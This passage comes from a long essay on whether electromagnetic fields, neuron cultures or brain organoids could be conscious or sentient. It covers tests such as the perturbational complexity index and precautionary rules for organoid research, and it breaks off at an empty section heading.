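Simulating the field could be slow. If each of 800,000 neurons affected every other, a program would have to calculate about 640 billion interactions at each step. If each affected only its nearest 200, in line with McFadden's estimate, the program would have to calculate 160 million. Neural tissue produces the combined field without calculating anything, which might make it faster or more efficient. That would be an engineering advantage, but a slower simulation can still give the same result.

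Some neuroscientists claim only that fields help the brain to compute. The abstract of the lecture *Cognition emerges from neural dynamics* (Neuronline, 2025) suggests that fields help to organise thought and allow energy-efficient analogue computing, but does not say that the fields are conscious. An accurate simulation would provide everything this view requires except the energy efficiency.

Engineers may already have made a chip that computes partly through fields. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex used artificial selection over 5,000 generations to make a reconfigurable chip distinguish two tones. The final circuit worked worse without certain components, even though no wires connected them to the input or output. McFadden attributes this to coupling through fields. The mechanism is uncertain, because he described coupling between the chip and a radio in 2020 but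 between the chip's own components in 2025. He now proposes a hybrid computer in which digital circuits generate fields that combine and change how the circuits switch. Percy and colleagues suggest that his theory could also apply to some experimental machines that compute with light or other waves and, like the chip and the proposed hybrid, contain no living cells.

Colin Hales has proposed hardware that would physically produce fields like those of neurons instead of calculating them with a program. Such a device could satisfy someone who thinks that chips lack a physical field. It would satisfy McFadden only if the field also affected the device's own parts, because he requires the field to have a causal influence.

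### A simulated field

Functionalists think a simulation could be enough for a mind. They can extend Chalmers's thought experiment by adding a computer that calculates how the lost field would have affected each silicon part and sends the result to that part. The causes of the person's reports of experience would then have the same structure as before, so functionalists see no reason to think the experiences have gone.

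A field theorist can reply that a simulated magnet attracts no iron. Percy and colleagues make a similar distinction. A computer can approximate how a field behaves and processes information, but it does not thereby have the field's physical properties. A functionalist can answer that simulating some processes also carries them out, since a simulated calculator really adds. The disagreement is about whether consciousness is more like magnetism or addition, and the fact that brains have fields does not settle it.

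McFadden's definitions make his reply harder to defend. He defines conscious information as information in the brain that correlates with what people report about their experiences. In the silicon brain, the numbers representing the field would correlate with the person's reports just as well. To exclude those numbers, he has to add that the information must be physically united, and his argument for this depends on the doubtful claim that a field unites information at every point.

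The theory would be easier to test if the field gave brains abilities that computers lack. In *Consciousness*, McFadden wrote that field theories distinguish consciousness from intelligence, which a suitable system of any material can have. In 2025, however, he argued that general intelligence requires consciousness, and that conventional computers therefore can't achieve it. His examples were interpreting a line by the war poet Wilfred Owen and working out how to free a rope from a bicycle wheel. Language models on conventional chips can now explain both. Percy and colleagues also cite a five-minute test in which people identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human more often than they did an actual human. These results count against the claim that intelligence requires a field, but they don't directly test for consciousness.

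In 2020 McFadden predicted that no conventional computer would ever be conscious, however fast. He expected a test within about a decade, as computers caught up with the brain's estimated speed of a billion billion calculations per second. A supercomputer passed that speed in 2022, but this neither confirmed nor refuted his prediction, because there was no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine.

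Functionalism also has problems. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) describes a simulated network of five neurons that all fired in response to green light, while red or blue light made only one fire. The researchers recorded the response to green and added a device to correct any neuron that departed from the recording. When they showed the network green light again, the neurons behaved exactly as they would have without the device, which never had to act. But the device would have corrected the response to red light to match the recording, so the network no longer performed the same computation. A functionalist who ties experience to computation seems to have to accept that a device that did nothing could change an experience.

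Functionalists can reply that a system may lose a capacity without any visible change, as when someone locks a car's steering on a straight road. It is less clear that an experience can depend on a capacity that the brain is not using at the time. Even if this objection to functionalism succeeds, it does not favour fields in particular, because any theory that bases experience on what actually happens in the brain, including the firing of neurons, avoids it.

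### An artificial field around living cells

Fröhlich and McCormick used electrodes to replay fields recorded in living animals to slices of cortex, and the slices' rhythm grew stronger. A neuron responds only to the electric field, which contains no information about its source.

This is true even of complicated fields. Consider a small patch of tissue and the potential *V* that neurons outside the patch produce within it. If the fluid conducts uniformly, this potential satisfies Laplace's equation,

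∇²*V* = 0,

and its values on the patch's boundary determine it everywhere inside. Electrodes that reproduced those boundary values would therefore produce exactly the same field in the patch as the living neurons did. Real electrodes are too few and too large to do this precisely, but that is a practical limit.

Suppose electronics replaced an organoid's own electric field with an identical artificial one. If the artificial field were a recording, it would not respond to the cells' activity, so the feedback between cells and field would be missing. If the electronics instead updated the field instantly from that activity, the organoid would have the same physical field and perform the same computation, and its cells would influence one another in the same way, though through the electronics. Only someone who thought the source of the field mattered could say that something was still missing.

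Engineers could go further and replace the organoid's neurons one by one with devices that took in and released the same currents at the same places. Unlike Chalmers's silicon parts, these devices would preserve the field. No living cells would remain at the end, but someone who located consciousness in the field would have no reason to say that consciousness had disappeared. Field theories therefore tend to undermine the fourth premise.

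### A cancelled field around firing cells

According to Percy and colleagues, Pockett proposed an experiment that would use voltage clamps, electronics that hold a voltage at a chosen value, to cancel the local field potentials while the neurons continue to fire. If this worked on an organoid, the tissue would be alive and active but would have lost its field.

Living tissue whose neurons fire without an electric field in the fluid around them is physically conceivable. The simplest models of an axon treat that fluid as a perfect conductor, in which no voltage differences can arise, and the model axon still fires. To cancel the whole external field in a real organoid, electrodes would have to absorb or supply current beside every patch of membrane, so an experimenter could cancel only the smoother, larger-scale part of the field. The field inside each membrane would have to remain, because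 neurons can't work without it. A resting voltage of 60 millivolts across a membrane 5 nanometres thick produces a field of 12 million volts per metre. The strongest fields in the brain are in the membranes of all its cells, so the theories at issue can't depend on field strength alone.

If the organoid has some experience before the clamps switch on, a functionalist would expect that experience to continue, because the cells still exchange the same signals. On Pockett's theory, the experience would end. On McFadden's theory, the answer depends on why the firing stays the same. If the field never affected the firing, it did not meet his condition of causal influence, so he would deny that the organoid was conscious in the first place. If the field did affect the firing, cancelling it should change the firing, unless the experimenters forced the neurons to fire as before.

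An organoid can't report an experience, so a direct test of Pockett's theory would need a person. But the person's report couldn't confirm the theory, because what people say depends on which neurons fire. If the firing stayed exactly the same, the person would say the same things whether or not the experience had ended. A reported change would mean that the firing had changed too, either because the clamps disturbed the neurons or because the field was influencing them, which Pockett denies.

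Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, consider nearly the opposite case. They imagine recording every action potential in a woman's brain while she sees a green light, then forcing the same neurons to fire in the same pattern. Next they block all her synapses, and finally they cut out her visual cortex and move it away while the replay continues there and in the rest of her brain. They argue that, under field theories, she would still experience green after the first two steps, because the field relevant to consciousness would stay the same, but might not after the third.

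This prediction is too simple because synaptic currents produce most of the slow field, so blocking the synapses would change the field even if every neuron fired on time. The replay also overrides everything that would normally influence the neurons, including the field. McFadden's theory requires the field to influence the neurons, so according to it she should lose the experience in the first step. Pockett's theory does not require this, so the experience could survive that step if the field kept its shape.

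### Fields without life, and life without fields

These cases show that having a field and having a metabolism are separate properties.

| | Its field affects its parts | Its field does not affect its parts |
|---|---|---|
| **It has a metabolism** | Active cortex | Organoid whose field electronics have cancelled |
| **It has no metabolism** | Chip with engineered field coupling | Conventional computer |

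A theory that requires only this kind of field allows for minds in active cortex and in the chip with field coupling. A theory that requires only metabolism allows for them in cortex and in the organoid with the cancelled field. To exclude both the chip and the organoid, a theory must require both the field and metabolism, and it needs a reason for combining them.

One practical defence of the fourth premise is that nobody has built a device that reproduces the field of a piece of cortex in detail, and doing so may be very hard. But this would only mean that living tissue is the best available source of the field. *The Conscious Electromagnetic Information (cemi) Field Theory*, McFadden's summary of his work, even predicts that computers that use field interactions to compute will be conscious.

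A second defence is that the fields of living tissue are special because ions produce them, whereas electrons carry the currents in a chip. The difference affects how fast and how precisely the currents can change, but two currents with the same size, position and timing produce the same field in the same surroundings, whether ions or electrons carry them.

The remaining defence is that a mind has to be alive. This would make the fourth premise true but also make the rest of the argument unnecessary. If minds require metabolism, a conventional computer can't have a mind, whether or not it has the right field.

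A neuron's field depends on its metabolism, and someone could use this fact to connect the two requirements. When a cell runs short of energy, its currents weaken, and so does its field. The field of living tissue therefore reflects how well its cells are keeping themselves alive, which a conventional chip's field does not. But an engineer could copy this link by giving each part of a device its own battery and making its field weaken as the battery ran down. A defender of the fourth premise who thought the copy still lacked something would have to argue that a cell's work to keep itself alive matters in its own right. That is a claim about life, and it would be just as plausible if neurons did not affect one another through their fields.

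## Whether cultures and organoids could be sentient

A beating heart has a metabolism and an electric field, but hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. So even if a mind needs one or both of these, it must also need something else. Researchers disagree about whether neuron cultures or organoids could have whatever else is needed, partly because they use the same words for different properties.

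A system is responsive if signals from outside change what it does, as they do in a thermostat. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defines intelligence in terms of what a system can do. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. It is sentient, in the sense most important for ethics, if some of its experiences feel good or bad.

A being can have some of these properties without others. People with blindsight, a result of damage to the visual cortex, can point to objects that they say they do not see. A being that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient. Even specialists use the word "sentient" in different ways. According to *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, some people call plants sentient because they respond to stimuli, while others reserve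 the word for beings with positive and negative experiences.

### The dispute over DishBrain

Kagan and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the neurons in DishBrain displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". They defined "sentient" as "responsive to sensory impressions", following an earlier paper by Friston and others. If "sensory impressions" means only signals, many other things are sentient too, including the deep Q-network that learned the navigation task, which also received signals and adjusted itself in response. If it means experiences, the Pong experiment did not show that the neurons had any.

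Thirty researchers objected in a letter in the journal that had published the experiment. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) defended the "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community" and challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and the other 28 commented on it and signed.

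In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) denied that they had oversold their work to attract attention. They wrote that they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary", a technical term like "surprise" and "belief", which name mathematical quantities in the free energy principle. They had added a clear definition after comments on a preprint. They also reported that less than 9 per cent of the response to their work was negative, but this figure doesn't measure whether the word was a good choice.

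The comparison with "surprise" is weak because it matters little whether readers take that word literally. "Sentience" has an established use in animal ethics and law, where it identifies the beings that people can harm. The philosopher Jonathan Birch recommends against the DishBrain definition for this reason. Birch (2024) points out in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* that some preparations of human brain tissue already meet that definition, but this does not show whether they can suffer. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre (2022), a neuroscientist described the cultures' behaviour as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

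Both sides wanted clearer terms. Kagan and colleagues proposed that papers include glossaries, as the organoid intelligence paper by Smirnova and colleagues does. A year later, *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024) invited other researchers to agree on shared definitions by the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Language models would help draft the starting definitions, and a weighted vote would decide any terms the experts still disagreed on. Authors would also state whether they were using a word for something measurable, such as learning, or for a subjective perspective, such as phenomenal consciousness.

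That last rule would have prevented much of the argument over DishBrain, but it is not yet standard practice. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, a January 2026 paper, still uses "sentience" for simple organisms that regulate themselves but, on its account, have no conscious experience. Agreeing on what the word means would also not settle whether any tissue in a dish feels anything.

### Islands of awareness

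An isolated organoid has no senses and cannot act. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini ask whether such a system could still be conscious. They define an island of awareness as a stream of experience that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed through movement.

The argument starts with people who lose part of their connection to the world. Some people who become blind still have visual dreams and hallucinations. Patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious although they can move little more than their eyes. The anaesthetic ketamine can block signals from the senses and the body while patients still have vivid, sometimes terrifying experiences. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, can make patients so unresponsive that they appear brain-dead, but some later recall having been vividly conscious.

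Doctors know about these experiences mainly because the patients recovered and described them. If the connection had never returned, the patients would still have had the experiences, but nobody would have heard about them. Bayne and colleagues therefore consider three kinds of tissue that might be conscious without any connection to the world: a brain kept alive outside the body, a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected to treat epilepsy, and an organoid.

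The argument that organoids could be sentient rests on their resemblance to a developing human brain. Their human neurons fire without outside stimulus. In 2019 Cleber Trujillo and colleagues found that cortical organoids alternated between quiet periods and strong, synchronised waves of activity, a pattern also seen in premature babies. Organoids also grow as intact wholes, whereas a disconnected hemisphere has suffered major damage. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, a more recent review, argues that many neuroscientists and philosophers have dismissed the idea too quickly.

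The presence of human neurons is weak evidence that a culture or organoid is sentient. Birch notes that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. People born without a cerebellum have trouble controlling their movements but can otherwise develop normally. Most of the neurons in a human brain therefore seem unnecessary for consciousness, so consciousness must depend on how neurons connect and what they do.

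Spontaneous waves do not show whether tissue is sentient either, because they also occur in unconscious brains. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments on pieces of cortex that surgeons had cut off from the rest of the brain. Pieces measuring 10 by 6 millimetres produced only bursts 10 to 30 seconds apart. Pieces measuring 30 by 20 millimetres produced a slow rhythm of about one cycle a second, like that of dreamless sleep. Even the smaller pieces were larger than most organoids. Isolated cortex therefore seems to fall into a sleep-like state, although Bayne and colleagues suggest that artificial stimulation might bring it out.

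### The case against organoid consciousness

Tim Bayne, who helped introduce the idea of islands of awareness, later argued in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) that organoids are unlikely to be examples. The paper starts with how organoids differ from brains. Organoids that grow without guidance develop cell types in random places, repeat some regions and lack others. Organoids that researchers guide towards a single region are more consistent but much simpler. Trujillo's organoids were of this simpler type, and nobody has shown that the pattern they shared with premature babies has anything to do with consciousness. The pattern may just be activity that a brain needs in order to develop.

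Better methods could remove these differences, so Croxford and Bayne also offer two arguments that would apply to a more mature organoid. According to their embodiment constraint, only a brain that has had a body and interacted with the world has a real chance of being conscious. Dreams and ketamine experiences are consistent with this constraint, because the brains that produce them spent years connected to a body. They compare consciousness to reading. Someone could conceivably be able to read without ever having seen a word, but everyone who can read has had experience with text.

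They support this constraint with evidence from development. Signals from the body and the senses strengthen some connections in a growing brain and remove others. Children born with cataracts in both eyes have lasting trouble seeing shapes if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten. Adults who develop cataracts see normally as soon as surgeons remove them, even decades later.

This evidence shows only that a brain needs input to develop particular abilities, which is weaker than the constraint. The children with cataracts were conscious before their operations. They also had their other senses and a body, so their case cannot show what happens to a brain that never had any input. The comparison with reading has a similar limit. Every brain known to be conscious has had a body, a blood supply and a skull, and this pattern alone does not show which of them is essential.

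The second argument is that conscious states represent something, a view shared by many theories that otherwise conflict. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it represents nothing unless someone or something uses it as a word. Similarly, activity in an organoid would represent a hand or a sound only if another part of the system used it that way. Croxford and Bayne think it very unlikely that current organoids use their activity like this. The argument can be rejected by someone who doubts that experience has to represent anything, and Croxford and Bayne acknowledge that several theories, including integrated information theory, leave room for conscious organoids.

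### Whether a game can replace a body

Croxford and Bayne limit their conclusion to organoids with no input or output. They say that an organoid with a robotic or computer interface might satisfy both constraints, and that there may be a strong case for caution about such systems. The cart-pole organoids at Santa Cruz had such an interface, as did the flat cultures in DishBrain.

Kagan and colleagues call the DishBrain cultures "embodied" because they played in a closed loop. This is a weak sense of the word, since a thermostat is also in a closed loop when it turns on a heater and then measures the warmer air.

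The embodiment constraint also requires a history, and these cultures played for only about four hours each on average. Human cells made by one of the study's methods took about 73 days to begin firing in synchronised bursts, so the cells had formed most of their network before a culture first played. The game supplied information through only eight electrodes, and the cells had no organs to regulate.

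The loop does more to weaken the argument about representation. The pulses carried information about the ball, and if the cells learned as Kagan and colleagues claim, activity in one part of the culture came to guide the activity in another part that moved the paddle. The culture may have used a very simple representation of the ball's position. But Croxford and Bayne treat representation as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, and they consider laptops and self-driving cars clear examples of systems that have representations.

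A closed loop therefore removes part of an objection to organoid consciousness but provides little evidence for it. A longer experiment could test whether a loop can shape tissue as a body does. Researchers could connect young organoids to a simulated body for months and give a second group the same pulses, regardless of that group's own activity. If only the first group developed more specialised and better-connected regions, the argument from development would be a weaker objection to organoid consciousness.

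### What four theories require

Theories of consciousness disagree about what organoids lack. According to global workspace theory, a brain becomes conscious of something when information from one specialised process suddenly becomes available to many others. Bayne and colleagues describe this as an "ignition" that involves circuits in the frontal and parietal cortex, or something that does the same job. According to integrated information theory (IIT), a system is conscious to the degree that its parts affect one another as a unified whole, a quantity called Φ (phi). The two previous sections describe the field theories and biological naturalism.

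The table applies the theories to current systems. "Fused organoids", or assembloids, are organoids of different brain regions that researchers have grown together.

| System | Global workspace | Integrated information | Field theories | Biological naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat culture | Sharing among specialised processes: not met | Parts that act as a unified whole: met, degree unknown | Field with the right structure or influence: unknown | Living cells: met. Regulation of a body: not met |
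| Game-playing culture | Sharing among specialised processes: not met, since software assigns the regions their roles | Parts that act as a unified whole: met, degree unknown | Field with the right structure or influence: unknown | Living cells: met. Regulation of a body: not met, since the game does not affect survival |
| Isolated organoid | Sharing among specialised processes: not met | Parts that act as a unified whole: met, degree unknown | Field with the right structure or influence: unknown, though slow waves occur | Living cells: met. Regulation of a body: not met |
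| Fused organoids | Sharing among specialised processes: unknown, since regions exist but ignition is unproven | Parts that act as a unified whole: met, but perhaps separately in each organoid | Field with the right structure or influence: unknown, as is its reach across the join | Living cells: met. Regulation of a body: not met |
| Digital simulation of an organoid | Sharing among specialised processes: not met, as in the organoid itself | Unified physical hardware: not met on a conventional chip | Physical field of the right kind: not met | Living cells: not met |

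These conclusions depend on the tissue's organisation, its field or its biological role, so they don't change when a culture plays Pong for a few hours, which leaves all three much the same. A more elaborate organoid would make the most difference under global workspace theory, which would also allow a computer to be conscious if it shared information in the right way.

IIT supports sentience in organoids more strongly than other theories do, but it also attributes consciousness to many other things. Croxford and Bayne note that it allows for some consciousness in thermostats, and Birch adds that its full version would extend to kidney organoids. *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025) argues that nobody could test the theory's core claims even in principle. IIT gives someone who does not already accept it little reason to worry more about a brain organoid.

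### Why behaviour and reports fail as tests

People usually judge whether someone is conscious by what that person says and does. An isolated organoid has no behaviour to judge. A culture that plays Pong does, but the software determines how its activity moves the paddle. If an engineer swapped two labels in the code, the same spikes would move the paddle down instead of up. Simple programs also play Pong far better than any culture, so skill at the game cannot be a sign of experience.

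A verbal report of pain would not help show that a culture is sentient. An engineer could connect the culture to a language model and train the system to produce sentences about pain whenever certain neurons fired. The words and their meanings would come from the model, and the culture would supply only the trigger.

Doctors face a similar problem with patients who cannot move, and have addressed it by measuring brain activity. Bayne and colleagues report that about 15 per cent of patients in a vegetative state can change their brain activity when asked to, for example by imagining an action. This test requires understanding language. Another test measures the brain's response to an unexpected change in a pattern of sounds, which requires hearing. An organoid can do neither, so we would learn nothing about its experience if it failed these tests.

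### The perturbational complexity index

The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Massimini and colleagues developed, does not require a patient to hear, understand or move. A magnetic pulse disturbs the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record how the disturbance spreads. Software divides the response into a grid of places and moments and marks each entry 1 if activity there differs significantly from activity before the pulse, and 0 otherwise. It then compresses the grid with the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which is related to the method behind zip files. The more distinct patterns the grid contains, the less it can be compressed.

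Using the formula in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, the index is

PCI = *c* log₂ *L* / (*LH*),

where *c* is the number of distinct patterns and *L* is the number of entries. *H* corrects for the share of entries, *p*, that are 1:

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A random grid scores about 1. Suppose a grid has 60 places and 100 moments, or 6,000 entries, and a tenth of the entries are 1. *H* is then 0.47, and a random grid of the same size and share of 1s would contain about 224 distinct patterns. A response with 90 patterns would score 90/224, or about 0.4.

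*‘Consciousnessoids’*, a paper on using organoids to study consciousness, explains that the score can be low for two reasons. The pulse may affect only a small area because the parts of the brain are not interacting, or it may spread widely but make every area respond in the same way.

The index works well in people. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* gives ranges of 0.19 to 0.31 for patients in a vegetative state and 0.32 to 0.49 for those in a minimally conscious state. The index also detects consciousness during dreams and under ketamine, when people do not respond but can later describe their experiences. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reports that a version for rats fell sharply under anaesthesia.

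In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, Colombi, Nieus, Massimini and colleagues (2021) tried the index on flat cultures of rat neurons. Left alone, such cultures fire in slow, synchronised bursts that resemble brain activity in deep sleep. In nine experiments, they stimulated each culture with 120 pulses at each of two sites and calculated the index from the spikes that followed. They then added carbachol, a drug that mimics one of the chemicals that keep a brain awake, and repeated the test.

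The drug made the cultures' spontaneous activity much more complex but raised the index only moderately. A similar change of state raises the index more in brain slices and whole brains. Colombi and colleagues suggest that flat cultures lack the necessary circuit structure, such as feedback loops and strong sideways connections. This is some evidence against consciousness in the kind of tissue that plays Pong, but it is limited because a score based on spikes from electrodes 0.2 millimetres apart cannot be compared directly with the ranges for patients.

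An organoid has more structure than a flat culture and might score higher. *‘Consciousnessoids’* proposes using the index on organoids, and *Beyond mimicry* (2026) proposes a version for both organoids and digital systems. A high score would be hard to interpret, because the boundary between 0.31 and 0.32 comes from human patients, whose condition doctors could also judge in other ways. Croxford and Bayne point out that nobody knows what score would indicate consciousness in an organoid. Applying the human boundary could produce false positives or miss a form of consciousness that depends on different patterns of activity.

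Bayne and colleagues compare the problem to the invention of the thermometer. Scientists had to develop reliable thermometers before they understood heat, and they did so by extending their measurements step by step. Researchers could likewise move from healthy adults to patients, then to animals, and finally to organoids. But thermometer makers could check their instruments against fixed points such as melting ice. No organoid is known to be conscious, so researchers have no similar reference point for checking the index.

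In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen make a more basic objection. Researchers validated these measures against other signs of consciousness in people and animals, and a disconnected island has no such signs. Cecconi and colleagues even suggest that Bayne and colleagues may not mean subjective experience when they speak of consciousness in these cases.

Outside the brain, a system can clearly be complex without having experiences. A cryptographic hash function is a short program that scrambles data. Changing one bit of its input changes about half the bits of its output, in a pattern that looks random but repeats exactly on every trial. A digital version of the index that compared the two outputs would give the program a score close to 1. A high score in an organoid would therefore justify further investigation, especially if the score fell under anaesthetics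 as it does in animals, but it would not prove that the organoid has experiences.

### Evidence of pain and pleasure

A conscious organoid might not be able to suffer. Birch notes that IIT, the theory most favourable to organoid consciousness, has no account of why some experiences feel good or bad. None of the field theories has a developed account of this either.

Birch compares views about which parts of the brain make sentience possible. The most restrictive views require parts of the prefrontal cortex that only primates have. Others require the neocortex of mammals, or a structure that has the same function in another animal, such as a bird. On the most inclusive views, the midbrain, or something like it in an insect, is enough. Birch argues that all of these views deserve to be taken seriously, but not the view that the spinal cord alone could feel pain.

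Current organoids are poor candidates for sentience on most of these views. An organoid of the cortex has the right types of cell but no midbrain or working neocortex. Birch is sceptical about sentience in current organoids because they lack a functioning brainstem, as do brain-dead people, who experts agree are not sentient. He would take the possibility seriously if an organoid developed a brainstem that controlled arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles.

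How much the missing brainstem matters depends on its role in consciousness, and Bayne and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The lower parts of the brain may only activate the cortex, in which case electrical or chemical stimulation could do this instead. Or their activity may itself be part of the physical basis of consciousness, in which case a stimulated cortex would still lack that part. The distinction is especially relevant to biohybrid computers because their electrodes stimulate the tissue constantly.

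Birch and Heather Browning have suggested that a working midbrain organoid might be conscious under the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory, which places the basis of experience in the midbrain. Croxford and Bayne reply that the midbrain matters in Merker's theory because it combines information about the body's needs with information about the world, so an organoid without a body or senses would have nothing to combine.

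Researchers have also proposed more direct signs of sentience, including the presence of particular brain regions and the release of particular neurotransmitters. *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* explains that these signs are hard to use because pleasant and unpleasant experiences involve regions across the whole adult brain, and nobody knows how closely an organoid's tissue would have to resemble them. For example, the dopamine that FinalSpark released onto its organoids does not show that they felt anything pleasant, because dopamine's role in reward depends on circuits that an organoid may not have.

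Learning to avoid a stimulus is not enough to show sentience either, because a system needs only a difference between outcomes to learn. In a task with a fixed number of moves, for example, a programmer can score good and bad moves as 1 and −1, or as 3 and 1. The best strategy is the same in both cases, although the second has no negative scores. The cultures in DishBrain may have changed their activity in ways that led to fewer random pulses. This could suggest that the pulses were unpleasant, but learning alone does not show whether either outcome feels bad, or feels like anything.

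Pain would be particularly surprising in an ordinary culture. It usually begins in nociceptors, sensory neurons that respond to injury. The brain has none, so surgeons can operate on it while the patient is awake. But researchers can add such neurons. In 2025 Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University joined four organoids into a model of the pathway that carries pain signals through the spinal cord and thalamus to the cortex. The model transmits the signals but lacks many of the brain regions that make pain unpleasant.

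Research on animals suggests a stronger test. An animal in pain may give up something it wants, such as food, to avoid the cause, and may stop doing so after receiving a painkiller. Researchers could look for a similar trade-off in an organoid that controls a simulated body, and check whether a painkiller changes it without affecting how the organoid learns other tasks. Checking the other tasks is essential because opioids such as morphine also quieten many neurons directly. Even a clear result would leave some doubt, because nervous tissue can respond to harm without causing any pain. After a complete spinal cord injury, for example, a person's leg can still pull away from a pinprick that the person does not feel.

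## How such systems should be treated under uncertainty

Laboratories have to decide how to stimulate neural tissue, how much of it to use and when to discard it, although nobody can yet test whether it feels anything. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) illustrates the harm a wrong guess can do with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who was 26 when an inflammation of her brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed that she was unconscious and did not explain her treatment. When she could communicate again, she described how frightened she had been and how much pain she had felt. Wrongly presuming that tissue can feel could also do harm, because the resulting restrictions could delay treatments for people with brain diseases.

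### Possible grounds of moral status

If something can suffer, its suffering matters to it, whatever it is made of. In *From the edge to the grounds of “sentientism”*, DeGrazia defends the view that moral status rests on sentience. In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu (2020) set the moral threshold at consciousness of any kind, because suffering first becomes possible there. They add that an organoid without pain receptors might still suffer from a lack of sensory input.

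Others hold that a human embryo has moral status because it could become a person, which a culture or an organoid presumably could not. Either might become sentient if researchers added enough tissue and connections, but in this loose sense the skin cells from which laboratories make neurons also have the potential to become sentient.

Human origin alone is a weak reason to give these systems moral consideration. Neurons grown from a donor's cells share the donor's genes, but so do a blood sample and a kidney organoid, and few people think these have interests. Relying on human origin would also mean treating DishBrain's human cultures differently from its mouse cultures, although both played the same game. Only whole organisms are members of a species, so a piece of human tissue, like a transplanted kidney, is not a member of the human species.

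*Neural organoids*, a 2026 report from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, cites an American study in which some participants felt that a metaphysical connection remained between donors and organoids grown from their cells. Such feelings are a reason to respect the donor's wishes, but they do not give the tissue moral status in its own right, because the interests at stake are the donor's.

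| Ground | Flat culture | Organoid | Digital simulation of an organoid | Do the field or metabolism matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Very doubtful | Doubtful now, less so if it gains more of a brain's structure | Possible only if the right program is enough | Yes, on some theories |
| Potential to become a person | No | No | No | Metabolism only, because tissue needs it to grow |
| Human origin | Yes, if the cells are human | Yes, if the cells are human | No | No |
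| Species membership | No | No | No | No |
| Relations to donors | Yes | Yes | Only if it uses a donor's data | No |

The field gap therefore affects moral status only through sentience. Someone who rejects the field theories of consciousness has no reason to treat a culture differently because of its field. Metabolism would matter directly if everything alive had moral status, but then bacteria would have it too.

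### Three rules for when to protect tissue

*The precautionary principle and the ethical governance of human brain organoid research* (Huang, Luo and colleagues) describes the precautionary principle as a proposal for cases where the evidence is uncertain but serious moral harm is possible. Supporters of the principle disagree about how much evidence should trigger protection.

Koplin and Savulescu treat an organoid as possibly conscious once it resembles the brain of a fetus at 20 weeks of gestation. This threshold is deliberately cautious, since some estimates put the start of consciousness at around 25 weeks and the start of pain at around 30. Less developed organoids are subject only to the ordinary rules for stem cells and human tissue. Once organoids reach the threshold, researchers may use them only if the expected benefits outweigh the possible harm and non-sentient material would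 not work instead. Researchers must also use as few as possible, choose those with the least capacity for suffering, and avoid severe long-term harm unless the purpose is critically important.

A third level covers mature organoids that can interact with their surroundings and might develop advanced mental abilities. Researchers would have to screen for these abilities and meet any resulting needs, perhaps including company. Koplin and Savulescu would still allow experiments on conscious organoids. They argue that only persons, who have capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, have absolute protection against harmful research, and they note that most people accept some harmful research on conscious animals.

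Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, propose protecting any organoid that contains structures or mechanisms that are sufficient for consciousness according to a serious, credible theory. Their examples are a midbrain, a thalamus and a cortical subplate, which is a layer beneath the developing cortex. In Britain, such organoids would come under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, which requires scientists to justify the harm they cause and to reduce it where they can. Birch and Browning reject fetal age as a guide because nobody knows when a fetus becomes sentient. They cite a proposal to be cautious from 12 weeks, when the first known fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate.

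This Act has been extended under uncertainty before. Birch recounts that in the early 1990s an official committee found too little evidence to say with certainty that octopuses and their relatives feel pain. The committee still recommended giving one species, *Octopus vulgaris*, the benefit of the doubt, and the government amended the Act accordingly.

The credible-theory rule does not specify how well a structure must work. Laboratories already grow organoids that model the midbrain and the thalamus, but these may have the right types of cell and still do little of what those regions do in an animal. Under Birch's later and more precise brainstem rule, an organoid becomes a "sentience candidate" if it develops or connects to a working brainstem, including the midbrain, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. Calling a system a candidate means that there is a realistic possibility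 it is sentient, that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore that possibility, and that enough is known about the system to design precautions.

Research on a candidate would need an ethical review that weighs harms against benefits. A temporary or indefinite ban on that type of organoid might also be appropriate. Birch would leave the choice to an informed democratic process, such as a citizens' panel. He also defines a weaker category, the "investigation priority", for systems that do not qualify as candidates but might after more research.

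Birch does not exempt organoids for being small, since he counts bees, which have only about a million neurons, as candidates. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would also count, which matters for biohybrid computers because their electronics already regulate the tissue. The background light that Kim and colleagues used to steady their cultures' bursts did not produce periods of sleep and waking, so it is not such a substitute. A controller that switched a cortical organoid between sustained active and resting states would be much closer.

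### Over-caution and lost medical benefit

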